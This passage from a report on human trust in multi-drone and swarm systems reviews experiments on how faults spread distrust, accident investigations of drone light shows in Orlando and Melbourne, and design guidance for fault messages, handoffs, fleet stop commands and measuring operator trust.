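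Participants rated the swarm's trustworthiness at an average of 3.67 out of 5 when 5 per cent of the robots were degraded, and 3.09 when half were. They also tended to intervene sooner in the worst case, after 14 seconds instead of 33. Neither trend was statistically significant. The pandemic had cut recruitment short, and Hamdan and colleagues calculate that they could reliably detect only effects that explained at least 5 per cent of the variation. The observed effects explained 3 to 4 per cent.

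*The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms* (Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment in which people were less willing to rely on a swarm as more of its members degraded, even after the analysis controlled for how many targets the swarm had found. Participants also thought that more degraded swarms found targets and explored the ground less efficiently.

This is less clearly a mistake than the students' distrust of three perfect drones. A swarm that has lost half its drones and still finds every target has fewer left to lose, so an operator may sensibly hesitate to send it on the next mission. But she would be wrong to abandon a search that is going well. Capiola and colleagues advise designers to show the swarm's performance and health so that people don't give up on a working swarm or trust a failing one. A display reading "search on schedule; 12 of 60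 drones lost; 8 more losses would delay it" would let the operator judge the current search and the remaining reserve separately.

### Thirteen fighter pilots

Nearly all of this evidence comes from students and members of the public. In *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?* (2024), Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues tested whether it applied to experts. They put 13 experienced fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator, each in charge of four uncrewed aircraft. Each pilot flew six missions, and in four of them one aircraft made an error.

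In Mator and Piper's experiment, reported in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, the faulty aircraft lagged behind in the formation and then corrected itself. If the pilot did not report this within 20 seconds, a controller pointed it out over the headset. At the end of each mission, the pilot chose one of the four aircraft to attack a ground target, then rated trust and workload. In some missions all four aircraft were the same type, called either "SNAKE" or "LION", and in others there were two of each.

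Dolan (2024) reports in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* that pilots did not trust the reliable aircraft significantly less when another one was faulty. They did report a higher workload for the faulty aircraft than for the reliable ones. Mixing the two types made no significant difference. Lyons told Dolan that the mission may not have given pilots enough reason to care about the type.

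A study of 13 people can easily miss the pull-down effect, so this result does not refute it. Suppose the true average fall in trust is half the standard deviation of the individual pilots' changes, which researchers would call a medium-sized effect. A simple comparison of 13 pilots' ratings with and without a faulty aircraft would detect it only about 38 per cent of the time. For an 80 per cent chance of detection, the fall would have to be about 0.85 standard deviations. Lyons stressed that this was one small study that others need to replicate.

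The pilots' task also differed from the students' in several ways at once.

| | Walliser and colleagues | Lyons and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 161 students | 13 experienced fighter pilots |
| Setting | Desktop simulation | Realistic cockpit simulator |
| Fault | One drone mislabels 30% of its targets | One aircraft lags in formation, then corrects itself |
| Identifying the faulty aircraft | Some students learned each drone's accuracy; others had to work it out | The pilot reported the error, or a controller pointed it out |
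| Relying on an aircraft | Accepting its label without looking | Choosing it for the attack |
| Distrust of the good aircraft | Higher than it should have been | No significant increase |

Expertise may have helped the pilots judge each aircraft separately. But the researchers did not test novices in the same simulator, so the mild fault or the headset reports could equally explain the result. An aircraft that falls behind once and catches up gives a pilot much less reason for distrust than one that mislabels three targets in ten.

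Newer evidence from a less realistic task again suggests a pull-down effect. *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (Jackson, 2026), a master's thesis at Old Dominion University, had people monitor two drones flying to their destinations while also managing an automated collision-avoidance aid. The experiment compared 60 per cent reliability with 90 per cent, and false alarms with misses. People trusted and used a perfectly reliable drone less when it was paired with a low-reliability one.

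Jackson found that people who had other work to do changed their behaviour as well as their ratings. With only two drones, however, the unreliable one was again half of the fleet. There is good evidence that distrust can spread from one drone to others when people have little experience of the system. There is too little evidence on experts with large fleets to assume that distrust will or won't spread, so a designer should test the actual operators.

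### Trust from a good record and trust from understanding

Component-specific trust can also lead an operator to miss a reliable drone's first mistake. If drone 2 has been right all morning, the operator will probably check its pictures least.

In *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions*, Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020) had 32 people supervise a simulated drone swarm that recommended whether to collect possible targets. When the recommendations were more reliable, participants trusted the swarm more, and this trust accounted for at least part of their greater reliance on it. They accepted more of the correct recommendations but rejected fewer of the wrong ones. Their response times did not change significantly.

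In a companion experiment, also with 32 people, the same researchers varied the swarm's transparency as well as its reliability. Trust based on either one was associated with more reliance and faster responses. But participants whose trust came from reliability tended to reject fewer wrong recommendations, while those whose trust came from transparency tended to reject more. An operator who knows how the swarm works can tell when to doubt it, but one who trusts it only because it has usually been right has no particular reason to question its next recommendation.

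These are correlations, so they do not prove that a more transparent display would make a given operator reject more mistakes. The experiments on explanations described earlier had mixed results on this point. It still makes sense to give the operator reasons for trust that change with the conditions, because a drone's overall success rate will hardly change when it flies from open ground into forest.

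### What operators hear before the mission

Operators also form an opinion of a system before they use it, from colleagues, instructors and the manufacturer. In *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, a thesis supervised by Mary Cummings, Clare (2013) tested how much these early opinions matter. Forty-eight students and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology each directed four simulated vehicles in two 20-minute missions. Scheduling software planned the vehicles' work, but its plans were not the best possible, so participants could improve the search by stepping in.

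After training, some participants read six quotations from earlier users who praised the software as fast and smart, others read six from users who disagreed with its plans, and a third group read none. A computer model of the task predicted that those who read the criticism would search 12 per cent more ground than those who read the praise, because they would trust the software less and guide it more.

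Reading praise raised participants' initial trust, but reading criticism did not lower it significantly compared with reading nothing. The amount of ground searched did not differ significantly between the groups across all participants. Those who read criticism destroyed more targets by mistake, and Clare suggests they may have had less attention to spare.

The prediction was more accurate for the 18 participants who played computer games at least once a week. Among these gamers, those who read the praise reported 35 per cent more trust and searched about 10 per cent less ground than those who read the criticism. Those who read the criticism asked for new plans more often, spent less time on each and sent vehicles to search more places. *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, the journal article based on the thesis, presents the result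 as a 10 per cent improvement in performance from lowering gamers' trust.

That reading goes further than the evidence supports, because the comparison involves only 11 people, six who read the praise and five who read the criticism, and the difference in ground searched narrowly missed statistical significance. It also compares criticism with praise, so the praise may have done harm without the criticism doing any good. The result is a reason for instructors not to oversell a system, especially to people comfortable with games, but not a reason to disparage it. The safest preparation is an accurate account of what the software does well and badly. If an instructor exaggerates its faults and the operator later finds it better than expected, the operator may also discount a genuine warning.

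### Identifying the faulty drone and the scope of the fault

A fault message should name the drone and the function that has failed. If drone 5's camera is blurred, the operator can still trust its navigation and battery readings, but the message "drone 5 unreliable" would lead her to stop using a drone that could carry a radio to the walker. Numbers, colours and names help her find the drone on the map, but the experiments with different-looking aircraft suggest they will not stop distrust from spreading to the other drones.

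The operator also needs to know which other drones might have the same fault. That depends on the cause, as these examples from a fleet of six show.

| Cause | Message | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty lens | "Drone 5: camera blurred. The other five cameras passed their check at 14:10." | Use the other drones as before |
| Software update | "Heat detector unreliable on drones 4, 5 and 6, which have the new version. Drones 1 to 3 have the old one." | Check pictures from drones 4, 5 and 6 |
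| Sun-warmed rock | "Heat detector unreliable over the scree slope, on all drones." | Check pictures from that slope, whichever drone took them |
| Unknown | "Drone 5 failed a detector test. Cause unknown. Tests of the other drones will finish at 14:20." | Check more pictures from every drone until then |

In the example of the sun-warmed rock, the mistakes depend more on the place than on the drone. An operator who kept a perfect record of each drone's mistakes would still draw the wrong conclusion, because she would blame whichever drone was searching the slope.

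A fault message should mention the healthy drones only if the software has checked them. "No other faults reported" is a weaker statement than "the other five passed the same test". The software also should not call a fault isolated just because only one drone has shown it so far.

The operators interviewed by Parnell and colleagues wanted much the same information. One said that after a failure in a swarm, they would want to know what the faulty drone and everything else would do. The message should therefore add, for example, that drone 5 is flying home and drone 4 is taking over its strip.

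### Training on faults

Walliser and colleagues recommend carefully designed cues and training to counter the pull-down effect, but their experiment did not test training. One operator interviewed by Parnell and colleagues argued that people need to have experienced difficult situations, "either for real or more likely in simulations". This would give new operators some of the experience on which the interviewees based their trust.

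The simulated faults should vary in scope. A single drone might have a damaged camera in one exercise, three drones might share a bad update in another, and the whole fleet might perform poorly over warm rock in a third. If every exercise has one bad drone among good ones, the trainee will learn to ignore the possibility of a shared fault. After each exercise, the instructor can ask her which drones she would still rely on and for which tasks, then show her their actual records.

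Trainees also need to see normal behaviour that looks like a fault. One interviewee imagined a swarm in which every drone tried to land when a crewed aircraft approached. An operator who did not know this procedure would find it "really disconcerting" and might lose trust in drones that were working correctly.

For at least part of the training, faults should occur about as often as they would in service. A trainee whose drones fail every five minutes may come to distrust a fleet that fails once a week. Shorter exercises can include more faults for practice, as long as the instructor tells her that the rate is artificial and shows her the real one.

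### Restoring trust after a repair

Software can try to restore an operator's trust with an apology, a promise or a reassuring message. If this works while the fault is still there, it will encourage the operator to rely on the drone too much. The display should keep the warning until someone has fixed the fault and tested the repair, and then show what has changed.

Finding the cause of a problem can be a relief, but it does not solve the problem. One operator in the Southampton interviews said the team felt "a little bit more at ease" after tracing a problem to the company that made the autopilot. They could be more confident in their own work but still needed an autopilot without the fault. Similarly, if drone 17 regains its satellite signal after leaving the cliff, its current position is reliable again, but the strip it missed remains unsearched and the same cliff could affect the next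 drone.

The rarer a fault was, the more testing should follow its repair. Suppose a detector that had been right 70 per cent of the time labels ten test pictures correctly after a repair. If the repair had done nothing, the chance of this would be less than 3 per cent, so the test is fairly convincing. But a detector that is wrong 5 per cent of the time would pass the same test about 60 per cent of the time. It takes 59 correct answers in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 5 per cent.

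Software can run such a test on stored pictures without using the operator's time. The pictures must resemble those that caused the trouble, since 59 correct answers over open ground would be very weak evidence of how the drone performs over forest. The message could then read: "Drone 5: lens replaced at 15:05, 60 of 60 test pictures correct, including 30 of forest." If nobody can test the repair during the search, the drone can still do work that does not depend on the repaired part, or the operator can check all of its pictures until it has a new record.

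## Preparing for the operator to step in

An operator who rightly distrusts some of her drones still needs a safe way to stop them. The pilot of a light show in Orlando, Florida, on 21 December 2024 had just lost several drones to collisions, but he judged that pausing the others would be more dangerous than letting them continue.

### The Orlando accident

The show's operator, Sky Elements, had laid out 500 drones, each weighing about a kilogram, on a small peninsula in Lake Eola. It was flying under Part 107 with a waiver. According to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), about five drones would not accept their launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi and had all 500 on the network about five minutes before the show. They then rebooted the whole fleet to make it "show ready". After the reboot, all systems showed green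 except on two drones, which the crew removed. They armed the rest and started the countdown.

The drones failed to rise in even layers. As they lit up and moved towards their first picture, some collided and fell, and one flew towards the audience. A drone hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest. He needed open-heart surgery, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026). Nobody had sent the launch file containing the final flight paths.

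The NTSB has since found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to position the centre of the show correctly over the launch site, according to WDBO's *NTSB* (2026). The centre was about five metres off, so the software assigned drones to the wrong flight paths, and several crossed during take-off. When the crew adjusted the centre, only 498 of the 500 drones received the change. WDBO's summary does not mention the unsent file, so it is unclear how much that contributed.

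The show's heading was also wrong by about 7 degrees. Rotating a show by an angle θ moves a point at distance r from the pivot by 2r sin(θ/2). A point 100 metres away therefore moves 2 × 100 × sin 3.5° = 12 metres. A point 10 metres away moves only 1.2 metres, so a crew checking the map against the launch site could easily miss the error. WDBO reports that the show shifted about 18 metres towards the spectators. The rotation alone would move a point that far if it were about 147 metres from the pivot.

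The rotation brought the geofence, the software boundary around the show, too close to the audience. Twelve days earlier the company had cut the geofence's buffer from five metres to one, but the pilot had not updated his laptop, so the old setting could have reduced the spectators' safety margin by another four metres.

### Checking the mission as well as the drones

The green display before launch was probably accurate about the drones themselves, but it did not cover whether they had the right flight paths for that site. Each mistake needed a different check.

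| Mistake | A check that could catch it |
|---|---|
| The crew had not sent the launch file | Every drone reports which file it holds, and the software compares it with the approved one |
| The centre was 5 metres off | The software compares each drone's measured position with the start of its flight path |
| The heading was 7 degrees off | Someone takes a position reading at a distant landmark and compares it with the map |
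| Two drones missed an update | The software refuses to arm any drone whose settings differ from the approved ones |
| The fence had an old setting | The software compares the setting with the company's current standard |

Comparing the drones with each other would have found the two that missed the update, but it can't find a mistake that all 500 share. WDBO reports that Sky Elements had no formal process for a second person to verify the critical settings. The company now requires a chief pilot or second in command to do this before launch, and allows more time for setup. The second person should measure the position and heading separately, because checking the same laptop would show them the same wrong numbers.

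The rescue worker needs similar checks before a search. Six healthy drones would all show green even if they were loaded with yesterday's search area. Her display should therefore report drone status and mission status separately, and any late change to the mission should reset the mission status to "not checked".

### Stopping a fleet in the air

After the collisions, the Orlando pilot watched the remaining drones and their data. He decided against a pause because of the steps it involved, the drones' flight paths and the difficulty of recovering them in mid-air. The remaining drones finished the show and landed without further incident. Nobody knows what a pause would have done, but his concern was reasonable, because a flight plan keeps drones apart only if they are in the right places at the right times. Drones that stop halfway need new routes home, and some of them may already be out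 of place.

As pilot in command, he had full authority to stop the show but no way of doing so that he considered safe, so giving him more authority would not have helped.

On 14 July 2023, a pilot in Melbourne ordered his fleet to stop. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm* (2025) reconstructs the flight from a screen recording and other data. The fleet of 500 drones took off for a show over the harbour. Fifteen seconds after the first one launched, 45 were reporting errors, mostly because they were out of position. Another 78 reported errors over the next 30 seconds, but the fleet still moved automatically towards the show area.

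About a minute after the first errors, the pilot ordered the drones to hold their positions. The command had no effect because he had not selected any drones to receive it. His second attempt, five seconds later, reached every drone still connected. Within another minute the control station had lost contact with almost 400, and 427 of the 500 ended up in the water.

The hold command could not save the drones because the wind was too strong for them to hold position. The wind in the show area was more than twice the manufacturer's limit of 8 metres a second. The control station had displayed the wind speed, but the pilot did not know it had this feature, and the software had no alert for wind above the limit. He had also spent part of the last half-hour moving the show to avoid a boat's mast, with a colleague helping by phone, while clients and crew interrupted him.

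The automatic move into the show area may have been the best point to intervene. If the software had required all drones to be in position before they left the launch site, the fleet would have stayed there without any action by the pilot. The company has since added several points in the launch sequence where the crew must decide whether to continue. It also sends up single drones to measure the wind before a show.

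A hold can help when the drones are able to carry it out. At another show, in Sydney on 25 May 2026, part of the fleet made emergency landings, which the operator blamed on a change in radio conditions. Boing Boing's *Vivid Sydney’s drone show became a drone rainstorm* reports that the pilots stopped the show, held the remaining drones in place and brought them back safely. But 89 drones were lost, and a witness quoted in Australian Aviation's *Earth-Bound* described one falling within metres of people. The ATSB is still investigating.

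### Why taking over is difficult

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers tend to automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people, including stepping in when the automation fails, usually in abnormal conditions. A person who rarely does the work loses the skill and knows little about what the system has been doing recently. Bainbridge also cited evidence that even highly motivated people cannot monitor a system effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

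If one of an operator's 30 drones loses its position every few hours, she will get plenty of practice at handling that fault. But she will get none with a fault that affects the whole fleet once a year, which is when she most needs a stop command.

*Avoiding automation surprise*, by Grindley, Phillips and colleagues, examines how drone pilots intervene in practice. *Automation surprise* is an operator's confusion when an automated system does something unexpected and she has to work out what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. The researchers interviewed nine pilots of medium and large drones, five from the Royal Air Force and four from commercial organisations. Each pilot described one occasion when they decided to intervene and one when the system acted or requested help.

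In three of the nine cases where the pilot decided to intervene, the aircraft had a fault that the system had not yet reported. Three others involved bad weather, two involved a mistake in the pilot's own inputs, and one involved another aircraft. The researchers asked for such events, so the counts do not show how common these events are. Even so, the cases show that a designer cannot count on an alert to start every intervention.

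One pilot recalled that automatic speed or height control can appear to do the opposite of what the pilot asked, and that "the urge is to take control until you realize what it's doing". Taking over at that moment could make a correct manoeuvre dangerous. To prevent this, when a drone moves unexpectedly, the display can give the reason beside it, such as "climbing to clear the ridge, then continuing west".

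The pilots also wanted to see trends. Suppose a drone that normally uses 1.5 per cent of its battery per minute is now using 3 per cent. It has 55 per cent left, and the low-battery alert sounds at 25 per cent. The alert will not sound for ten minutes, but a graph showing the actual rate beside the normal one would reveal the problem now. The pilots also commented on the lack of sound, or on how much hearing the aircraft had helped when they flew crewed planes or controlled a drone from nearby. With a fleet, playing 30 simulated engines at once would be useless, but the software could play the sound of one selected drone.

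Pilots sometimes intervened without taking the controls. One responded to unreliable data by increasing the aircraft's airspeed, which left a larger safety margin while the automation kept flying. Another deliberately let a protection feature work "rather than completely take control back and panic". Small interventions like these suit a fleet better than manual flight because the operator can make one and then return to the other drones.

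More than half of the interviews were with Reaper crews, who share the work of flying one large aircraft, whereas a fleet operator has many aircraft and perhaps no crew. The researchers also excluded events that ended in a crash, so the interviews provide more evidence about successful interventions than about failed ones.

### Who should start a handoff

Software that takes work from an operator, or returns it, can suggest the change or make it without asking. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches with 24 US Army aviators. In a desktop simulation, each aviator had to keep a moving circle on target, respond to lights, tune radios and manage fuel, all at once. When a model estimated that their workload was too high, the software offered to automate one of these tasks or automated it without asking. When the estimate fell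 too low, the software offered to return the task or returned it without asking.

In half of the sessions, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds that triggered a change. The researchers occasionally froze the simulation and asked questions to measure situation awareness. The average scores are shown below on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Suggested, no panel | Automatic, no panel | Suggested, with panel | Automatic, with panel |
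|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the current state | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Understanding it | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Anticipating what comes next | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.72 |

The aviators understood the situation much better when they made the switch themselves. One sample question for this measure asked which tasks had been automated in the previous round, which people can answer more easily when they made the decisions themselves. The result still matters because someone about to intervene has to know what the software is controlling. The aviators were also worse at perceiving the current state when they had to respond to suggestions, perhaps because the suggestions took some of their attention.

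Vogl and colleagues recommend that the system suggest handoffs for the operator to confirm by default, and make them automatically only in emergencies. They also advise hiding the panel during demanding work, partly because they conclude that it made anticipation worse. But average anticipation was better with the panel, as the table shows, and so was the average for how efficiently people handled several tasks. The advice to let people confirm a handoff therefore has better support than the advice to hide the panel.

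The experiment did not include drones or real emergencies, and the tasks could usually wait a few seconds. In a fleet, the worst handoff would occur when a drone runs into trouble at full speed and passes control to an operator who is looking at something else. The drone should enter a safe state before requesting help. If the operator doesn't accept the handoff, the drone should stay under automatic control and follow a plan she already knows.

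### A time budget for stepping in

A designer can check whether an operator could intervene in time by comparing the time available with the time the operator needs. Suppose a drone flying at 15 metres a second is 150 metres from a boundary it must not cross, so it will reach the boundary in 10 seconds. If the operator has to scan 12 drones at three seconds each, a full round takes 36 seconds. On average, she reaches the right drone after 18 seconds, when it is already 120 metres past the boundary.

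The real budget is even tighter, because the command takes time to arrive and the drone takes time to stop. A drone flying at speed v that brakes at a metres per second squared needs this much distance:

Distance = v × (operator's time + link delay) + v²/2a

Suppose the link delay is one second and the drone, flying at 15 metres per second, brakes at 3 metres per second squared. Once it starts braking, it needs 15²/(2 × 3) = 37.5 metres to stop. With an alert that names the drone, the operator might take two seconds to notice, three to understand and two to send the command.

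| How the drone comes to stop | Operator's time | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| She finds it by scanning, then sends a command | 20 seconds | 353 metres |
| An alert names it while she is free | 7 seconds | 158 metres |
| An alert names it, but she spends 20 seconds finishing with another drone | 27 seconds | 458 metres |
| It stops by itself | None | 38 metres |

Even with a good alert and nothing else to do, the operator would stop the drone about eight metres past the boundary. If a quicker button saved her one second, the drone would stop about eight metres short of it, but a distraction of little more than half a second would use up that margin. The designer could instead set the alert to sound 458 metres from the boundary, but over a small search area it would sound almost constantly. The drone therefore has to enforce the boundary itself, and the operator can decide afterwards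 where it should go.

Seven seconds is also optimistic for a confusing fault. The Melbourne pilot was watching a single swarm with a copilot beside him and still took about a minute from the first recorded errors to his first attempt to stop it. Designers should use times measured in rehearsals with unexpected faults, including the time lost to mistaken commands.

### Commands to hold, land and return

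The operator should be able to tell one drone, a group or the whole fleet to hold, land or return. None of these commands is safe everywhere. *Drone FEEDBACK Edition 14* (2025), from CHIRP, a British programme that collects confidential safety reports, describes an incident that seems to have begun when a drone started to return home and climbed into overhead power lines.

| Situation | Hold | Land here | Return |
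|---|---|---|---|
| Drones stacked above the launch site | Usually safe for a short time | Upper drones may descend onto lower ones | Drones may meet on the way down |
| Over water or people | Gives the operator time | May lose the drone or injure someone | Usually best if the battery allows |
| Below a power line or overhang | Usually safe if the drone knows its position | Depends on the ground below | Unsafe if the drone climbs first |
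| Wind above the drone's limit | The drone may drift into others | May be the least bad choice over clear ground | The drone may be unable to make headway |
| No position fix | The drone may drift | Possible if its camera shows clear ground | The drone may fly the wrong way |

Wind can prevent a drone from returning long before it makes the drone uncontrollable. A drone that flies at 15 metres a second covers 900 metres in one minute in still air. Against a wind of 12 metres a second, the same distance takes five minutes, and the battery may not last.

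Returning a whole fleet also creates a queue. If 30 drones share one landing place and each landing takes 30 seconds, the last one lands after 15 minutes. If they all have ten minutes of battery left, only 20 will land in time. The plan therefore needs more landing places or an earlier return.

A designer can prepare the commands in this order.

1. Divide the mission into phases, such as launch, transit, search, descent and landing, and list what is below, above and around the drones in each.
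2. Simulate every command from points throughout the plan. For a ten-minute flight, starting every ten seconds gives 60 points, or 180 runs for three commands to the whole fleet. Groups and single drones need runs of their own, because the drones that did not receive the command will keep moving.
3. Repeat the runs with the faults that would make someone want to stop. Put some drones out of position, remove others and add wind up to and beyond the limit. The software must calculate routes home from where the drones actually are, because the planned positions may be wrong.
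4. Where no command is safe, change the mission. The designer could space the drones further apart, move the route away from people or add a place to wait. A warning that stopping is dangerous at that point would leave the operator in the same position as the pilot in Orlando.
5. Try the commands with a few real drones, then with enough to reveal problems with radio traffic and landing queues.

An operator should be able to hold the whole fleet with one action, without selecting drones first, so that someone in a hurry cannot repeat the mistake made in Melbourne. An accidental hold will usually cause only a short delay, provided the simulations have shown that holding is safe in that phase. Landing the whole fleet should require confirmation, because an accidental landing could put drones in a river. If holding is unsafe in a phase, the same button should start whichever action is safe, and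 its label should change to show which action that is.

The operator also needs to know which drones received the command. With a message such as "Hold sent to 30; 28 holding; no reply from drones 9 and 17", she can see which drones to check next. A hold is only temporary, so the display should show how long each drone can continue it and what happens when that time runs out.

Switching off a drone's motors is a separate emergency command. The Melbourne copilot used it on a drone that was flying away. The command takes effect immediately and makes the drone fall, so it should have its own protected control and never appear beside "land" in a menu.

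### When the radio link fails

A drone that loses its link can't receive a stop command, so each drone needs to be told before takeoff what to do if that happens. The instruction should change with the phase of the mission. A drone over open hillside might hold for 30 seconds in case the link comes back, then return at a height reserved for it. A drone below a power line should first back out the way it came, then climb.

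An instruction that suits one drone may be dangerous when the whole fleet follows it. If radio interference cuts off 30 drones and each heads straight for the launch site, they will arrive together with nobody able to direct them. Giving each drone a different height, waiting place and landing time can prevent this. The simulations should include losing contact with half the fleet as well as all of it, because when only half are cut off, the connected drones have to avoid others that the operator cannot command.

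The designer must also decide what the drone does with a command it received before the link failed. If the operator orders a hold and the link then fails, the drone should not resume its search just because it has lost contact. It could hold for an agreed time and then follow its lost-link instruction. When contact returns, it should report what it is doing and wait for her to release it.

While the drone is out of contact, the map can show only its expected position. A hollow symbol and a message such as "Drone 9: no contact for 40 seconds; due to start return at 14:32" would keep the operator from mistaking a prediction for an observation. She can then move the other drones out of its way.

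### Showing who has control

The fleet display marks whether the software or the operator controls each drone, and it also has to show when a handoff is pending. If the software sends a request for help with drone 12, for example, the drone's mark could change from "software" to "software, waiting for you". It should change to "you" only when the operator accepts. If she gives the drone back, the mark should still read "you" until the software confirms that it has taken over and shows what it will do first.

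Some automatic protections should remain active while the operator is in control. If she tells drone 12 to hold and drone 3 comes too close, drone 12 may have to move. The display should explain this with a message such as "holding, moved 10 metres to avoid drone 3", or she may think the drone has ignored her command and start trying to override the automation. If the system lets her switch off protections, she should also know which ones she has switched off.

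After a fleet-wide hold, each drone should wait for the operator to release it. She may want to release five of the six drones over the valley and keep the last one still while a colleague examines its camera. A single "resume" button would restart all six, including the one that prompted the hold.

The operator needs to practise all of this before a real fault occurs. Grindley and colleagues recommend training on faults of different severity, including those that develop gradually, and on how the automation responds to them. For a fleet, that training should include stopping it in every phase, recovering it with some drones missing and dealing with a command that fails. She can do most of this in simulation, but at the start of an ordinary flight she can also hold the real fleet above the launch site for ten seconds and check that every drone has obeyed. This uses very little battery and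 could reveal a faulty command while the drones are still over ground that the crew has cleared.

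## Testing whether operators rely on the fleet correctly

An operator who can stop any drone may still stop the wrong one, or leave a faulty one flying because she believes its reports. Testing the finished system therefore has to cover her judgement as well as her controls. Testers can ask her how much she trusts the fleet, watch what she does, or try to infer her trust from her eyes, her heartbeat or the drones' recent performance.

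| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire after the mission | Her overall attitude | When it changed, and which drone or function she had in mind |
| Rating during the mission | Changes in her attitude | Whether the drones deserved it; it also adds to her work |
| Accepting, checking and overriding | What she does | Why she did it |
| Gaze and heart rate | Where she looks and how aroused she is | Whether trust, workload or excitement is the cause |
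| Computed estimate | Her likely trust between ratings | Drone errors that nobody has noticed |

### Why high trust is not a pass mark

If operators rate their trust in a fleet at 6 out of 7, that may be reasonable when its detector is right 95 per cent of the time. If a software update lowers the detector's accuracy to 70 per cent and the rating stays at 6, operators may be trusting the fleet too much. A manufacturer could also raise the rating by hiding doubtful readings. A tester should therefore vary the quality of the automation and check whether operators' trust and reliance change with it.

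Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested whether 22 US Army drone operators would place more trust in a more accurate aid. Each operator spent an hour in the Army's simulator controlling one drone's camera while an automated aid pointed out possible enemy vehicles. The aid was 90 per cent accurate for half of the operators and 70 per cent accurate for the rest. Two trust questionnaires showed no significant difference between the groups. The group with the better aid agreed more strongly with one statement, that when unsure they believed the system rather than themselves. With 11 people in each group, the questionnaires could easily have missed a moderate difference, and a single statement could differ by chance. Still, a company could not use these results to show that operators had noticed how accurate their aid was.

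One of the two was the most widely used trust questionnaire, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate 12 statements, such as "the system is dependable", from 1 to 7. Seven of the statements express trust and five express distrust. Researchers often reverse the ratings for the distrust statements and average all 12 into a single score.

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the scale on 1,485 people, who watched videos of a driverless car and a chatbot, one working well and the other failing. A single score fitted the answers badly. Separate scores for trust and distrust fitted better, though still not well on every measure. The two scores correlated at −0.70, so each accounts for only about half the variation in the other. An operator might find the drones dependable and still be wary of what they could do near people, which an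 average of all 12 answers would hide.

Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* that the scale, which at least 100 reports had used unaltered, also tends to produce favourable answers. A score above the midpoint is therefore weak evidence that operators trust a fleet. Comparing two displays is safer, but only with the same questionnaire. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (2024) found that Jian's scale and a newer one measure different things.

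### Ratings during the mission

The *Continuous Online Numerical Score* (CONS) is a trust rating from 1 to 5 that operators give while they work. In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) tested it with 28 people, five of whom had worked as drone pilots or sensor operators. Each directed four or eight simulated drones in four 12-minute searches for tornado survivors. They pressed one key to raise the rating, another to lower it and a third to keep it the same. A prompt flashed 30 seconds after each rating.

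The software also recommended flight paths. Every three minutes it switched between good paths and poor ones, which could lead through smoke or out of the search area, and nobody told the participants. Those who had reported more trust were more likely to accept recommendations unread. But participants accepted only 23 of the 841 sets of recommendations unread, so the study provides little evidence about blind acceptance. They rejected 96 unread and read 81 per cent before responding.

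The ratings did not correlate meaningfully with mission performance, and participants often ignored the prompt until a researcher told them to answer. In real operations, an operator will probably skip the rating when she is busiest, which is when a tester would most want it.

In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) put the rating on a tablet in an F-16 simulator, where 14 pilots and 14 novices each directed four uncrewed aircraft. Ratings averaged 3.8 in missions the researchers classed as having good advice and 2.4 in those with bad advice. The link between ratings and performance was again not significant. Participants learned after each decision whether they had been right, so they had a better basis for their ratings than most operators would have.

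Scielzo and Lin conclude that the quality of the first few recommendations set the level of trust for the rest of a mission. This is uncertain, because their table and text are inconsistent about what advice was given in two of the four missions. However, Hartzler and colleagues also found that people rejected more good recommendations throughout a mission that began with poor ones. A tester should therefore vary the order of good and poor recommendations, because the opening minutes may otherwise determine the result.

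### Accepting, checking and overriding

Operators' behaviour is more direct evidence of reliance, but it is easy to misread. Hartzler and colleagues treated reading a recommendation before deciding as a sign of moderately low trust, but it may equally be good practice. They suspect their participants checked so often because they had time to, so the same people might check much less under a heavier workload.

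An operator who accepts a recommended plan might have chosen it without the recommendation. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore measure reliance only when the person and the software disagree. Testers can do the same in trials where they record the operator's own choice before showing her the recommendation.

Counting cases where people already agreed with the AI can reverse a test's verdict on whether they rely on it too much or too little. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets on people given AI advice, in tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake videos. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer only 34 per cent of the time if it was right and 20 per cent of the time if it was wrong. By this measure, they relied on the AI too little. A tester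 who counted every acceptance could have concluded that they accepted too much.

Tests also need to include both false alarms and missed faults. Dixon and Wickens, in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, distinguish how operators respond when an alarm sounds from how far they depend on the system when it is silent. False alarms mainly affect the response to alarms, and missed faults mainly affect dependence on the system when it is silent. An operator who has had many false alarms may be slow to answer a real one, while one whose system has missed faults may keep checking the drones herself. A single count of interventions would not separate these effects.

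### Gaze, heart rate and computed estimates

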